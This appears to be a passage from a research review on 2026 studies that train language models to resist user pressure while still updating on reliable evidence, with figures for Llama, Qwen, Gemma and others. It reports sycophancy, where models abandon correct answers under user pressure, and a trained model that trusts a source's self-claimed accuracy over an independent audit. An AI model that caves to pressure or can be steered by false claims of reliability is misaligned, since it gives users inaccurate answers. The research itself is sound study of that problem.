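In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) looked for the same loss in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using four existing question sets. They measured how often a model gave up a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after reading a relevant note.

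Preference training shows a model pairs of responses and teaches it to favour the better one. Using it to train Llama-3.1-8B to withstand pressure on a fact-checking set cut the model's rate of giving in by 32.9 points, but also cut its rate of correcting mistakes by 53.7 points. On questions about obscure people and things, however, the same training reduced giving in by 41.9 points and increased correction by 9.6. Three of the four models showed some trade-off on three of the four sets, though some losses were only a few points. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, already resisted pressure well, and the training made it give in more.

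Training models jointly to resist pressure and accept evidence helped, but left trade-offs on one to three sets per model. The parts of the models that drove the two behaviours also overlapped substantially, which fits the finding of Shapira and colleagues that pruning away sycophancy also weakened useful corrections.

Reinforcement learning can reward a model separately for resisting pressure and for accepting evidence. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, gave models one reward for answering as they would without pressure and others for following the passage in the prompt. All five models they trained improved on both. On a separate benchmark with forms of pressure absent from the training, the models' tendency to adopt a user's wrong answer fell by up to 17 points.

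This reward, however, doesn't teach the model to reject a bad passage, because each question has two opposing passages and the model is rewarded for following whichever one it is given. The reward also treats "As an expert, I believe..." as pure pressure, although the right likelihood ratio is above 1 if the speaker really is an expert.

### Teaching a model to use stated reliability

In a follow-up, *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) show why balancing resistance against updating isn't enough. Their training examples rewarded a model for holding firm against bare pressure and for accepting testimony, whether or not it was reliable. The table shows what happened to Qwen2.5-7B as they gave more weight to accepting testimony.

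| Weight on updating | Follows a reliable source | Rejects a chance-level source | Resists bare pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 85% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% | 56% |
| 1 | 83% | 3% | 36% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% | 31% |
| Untrained model | 67% | 52% | 16% |

The weight sets how readily the model defers to any source, reliable or not. No setting makes the model both follow the reliable source and reject the useless one most of the time. The untrained model did both slightly more than half the time, so the training reduced its ability to tell the two sources apart.

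The remedy was to make the right response depend on the source's reliability. As in the test of Gemma 3 12B with an adviser, a model should switch only if the source's stated accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. A source with 75% accuracy should change an answer held with 70% confidence but not one held with 80%, so a model can't succeed by memorising a response for each accuracy.

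After preference training on such cases, Qwen2.5-7B made the right choice 84% of the time, up from 64%. Explaining the rule in the prompt instead gave 72%. Llama-3.1-8B reached 87% after training, averaged over three runs.

The model still only partly accounted for its prior. As its initial confidence rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the accuracy it required before switching should have risen by the same amount. Averaged over the three runs, it rose from 0.75 to 0.89, about half as much. Choices between two answers also can't fully measure calibrated deference, because a model that should move from 0.6 to 0.45 would also pass if it moved to 0.05.

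The model had seen only decimals in training, but the training carried over to percentages (81% correct) and, less well, to accuracies it had not seen (66%). The model failed on phrases such as "correct on about 3 of 4 comparable cases" (43%), which is a problem because counts are otherwise the clearest way to state reliability.

More seriously, the model learned to believe what sources claim about their own accuracy. When a source's claim conflicted with an independent audit, the trained model followed the audit 25% of the time, down from 46% before training. A dishonest source could therefore persuade the model by claiming 95% accuracy. Yang and Yeung suggest adding conflicts between audits and claims to the training data, but they haven't tested this.

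### Recognising copied reports

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained models to distinguish a new observation from a report that repeats an old one. Their prompts give a prior, each source's record, and a statement of where every report came from. In one example the question is whether a valve is open, with a prior of 0.65. Ava has made 8 correct measurements and 2 incorrect ones, and Ben 5 and 1. Someone with no initial view of their accuracy should now expect each of them to be right 75% of the time. After Ava measures the valve and finds it open, a second report saying "open" should have the following effect:

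| Second report | Correct probability that the valve is open |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Cleo repeats Ava's result | 0.85 |
| Ava measures again | 0.93 |
| Ben makes his own measurement | 0.94 |

Ava's second measurement is slightly weaker evidence than Ben's because both of her results are doubtful if she is less accurate than her record suggests.

Huang and colleagues first trained models on the correct probabilities alone. Their own method, Latent Quotient Evidence Training, adds penalties across related prompts. It penalizes the model if its log-odds change when a copy arrives, if new evidence after a string of copies doesn't move them by the right amount, or if they depend on the order of two reports.

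With the simpler training, eight successive copies moved Qwen3-4B by an average of 1.01 in log-odds, enough to raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.73. With the added penalties, they moved it by 0.09, and the typical error in its response to new evidence fell by 41%. Phi-4-mini, the other model tested, improved by similar amounts. The models still responded to a single new measurement about as accurately as before, so the improvement didn't come from ignoring all evidence.

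However, the comparison favors the method. None of the prompts in the simpler training contained a report that only repeated another, so those models had no chance to learn how much weight to give a repeated report. A fairer baseline would be trained on the same repeated reports as the method, with the correct probabilities attached.

The gains carried over well to longer chains of copies, new subjects and new wordings, but poorly to priors and track records outside the training range, where Qwen's error on new evidence fell only from 0.98 to 0.87 in log-odds. The models seem to have learned to discount copies without learning a general method for weighing evidence by its source's reliability. The models also need an accurate account of where each report came from, which web pages seldom provide.

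### Training on a Bayesian's choices

A developer can also train a model to imitate someone who updates correctly. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained this way to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one and then learns which one the user preferred. The user's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time stay fixed, so the model can gradually infer them.

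One version of Gemma-2 9B learned to copy the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes's rule exactly. Another learned from the flights the user actually preferred. In the final round, the first agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the untrained model was close to the 33% expected by chance. This measure favours the model that copied the program, but that model also predicted the user's true choice better.

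A model learns more from the program's guesses than from the right answers because, in early rounds, nobody could work out the user's preferences from the evidence. Training on the true choice therefore penalises a sensible guess that happens to be wrong. The program's recommendation depends only on evidence the model has also seen.

The limit in the title concerns the source of the remaining errors. Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs about the user from its internal activations and put them into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the Bayesian program only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already using its beliefs nearly as well as possible, and most of its errors came from the beliefs. For the model trained on true choices, the same step added 9 points. The claim holds less well for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose Bayesian-trained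 version gained 7 points.

Copying the Bayesian program's choices did not teach the model how confident to be. The model gave its chosen flight an average probability of 0.74, while the program gave its own choice 0.46. The experiment tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on one highly structured task, so it doesn't show whether the skill would help with conflicting web pages. It may not, since fine-tuning on withdrawn premises carried over little from one puzzle to another.

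This result suggests that imitation can teach Bayesian choices in some tasks, even though imitating correct responses left a model at 50% in the follow-up by Yang and Yeung, where only preference training worked. In BASIL, too, fine-tuning a model on its most consistent answers made it more consistent, but also more deferential to third parties.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, examined how reinforcement learning changes the weight a model gives its prior against contrary evidence. To know the prior exactly, they trained small models from scratch on 9 million simple games. In one type of game, a key normally opens a chest 80% of the time, but in 5% of games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The correct probability that the lock has changed rises from 5% to 21% after the key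 fails once and 57% after it fails twice. The hammer becomes the better choice once this probability exceeds about 44%.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly matching the correct probabilities that the lock had changed. Rewarding them for winning changed these figures to 10% and 77%. Their decisions improved, since the best policy is never to switch after one failure and always to switch after two. But their choices no longer matched the probabilities, because the reward for winning didn't require calibration.

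The models also had to try the right action before they could learn it. When a switch to the hammer appeared in at most 1 of 232 training-game decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and the models lost a quarter to a half of their small initial tendency to do so. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, and the model learns to switch only from groups where at least one attempt switches and wins. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning to switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch even though the switch had appeared in only 1 of 232 decisions.

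Training for resistance first and hoping to restore updating later may therefore be risky. If a model accepts warranted corrections only 1% of the time, reinforcement learning would have few successes to reinforce. This is an extrapolation, because the models had at most 85 million parameters and played only these games. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also looked at OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary language model, and found that it switched less readily when its prior was stronger. They couldn't repeat the training experiment on it because it won only 60% of even the normal games, losing mostly through invalid moves.
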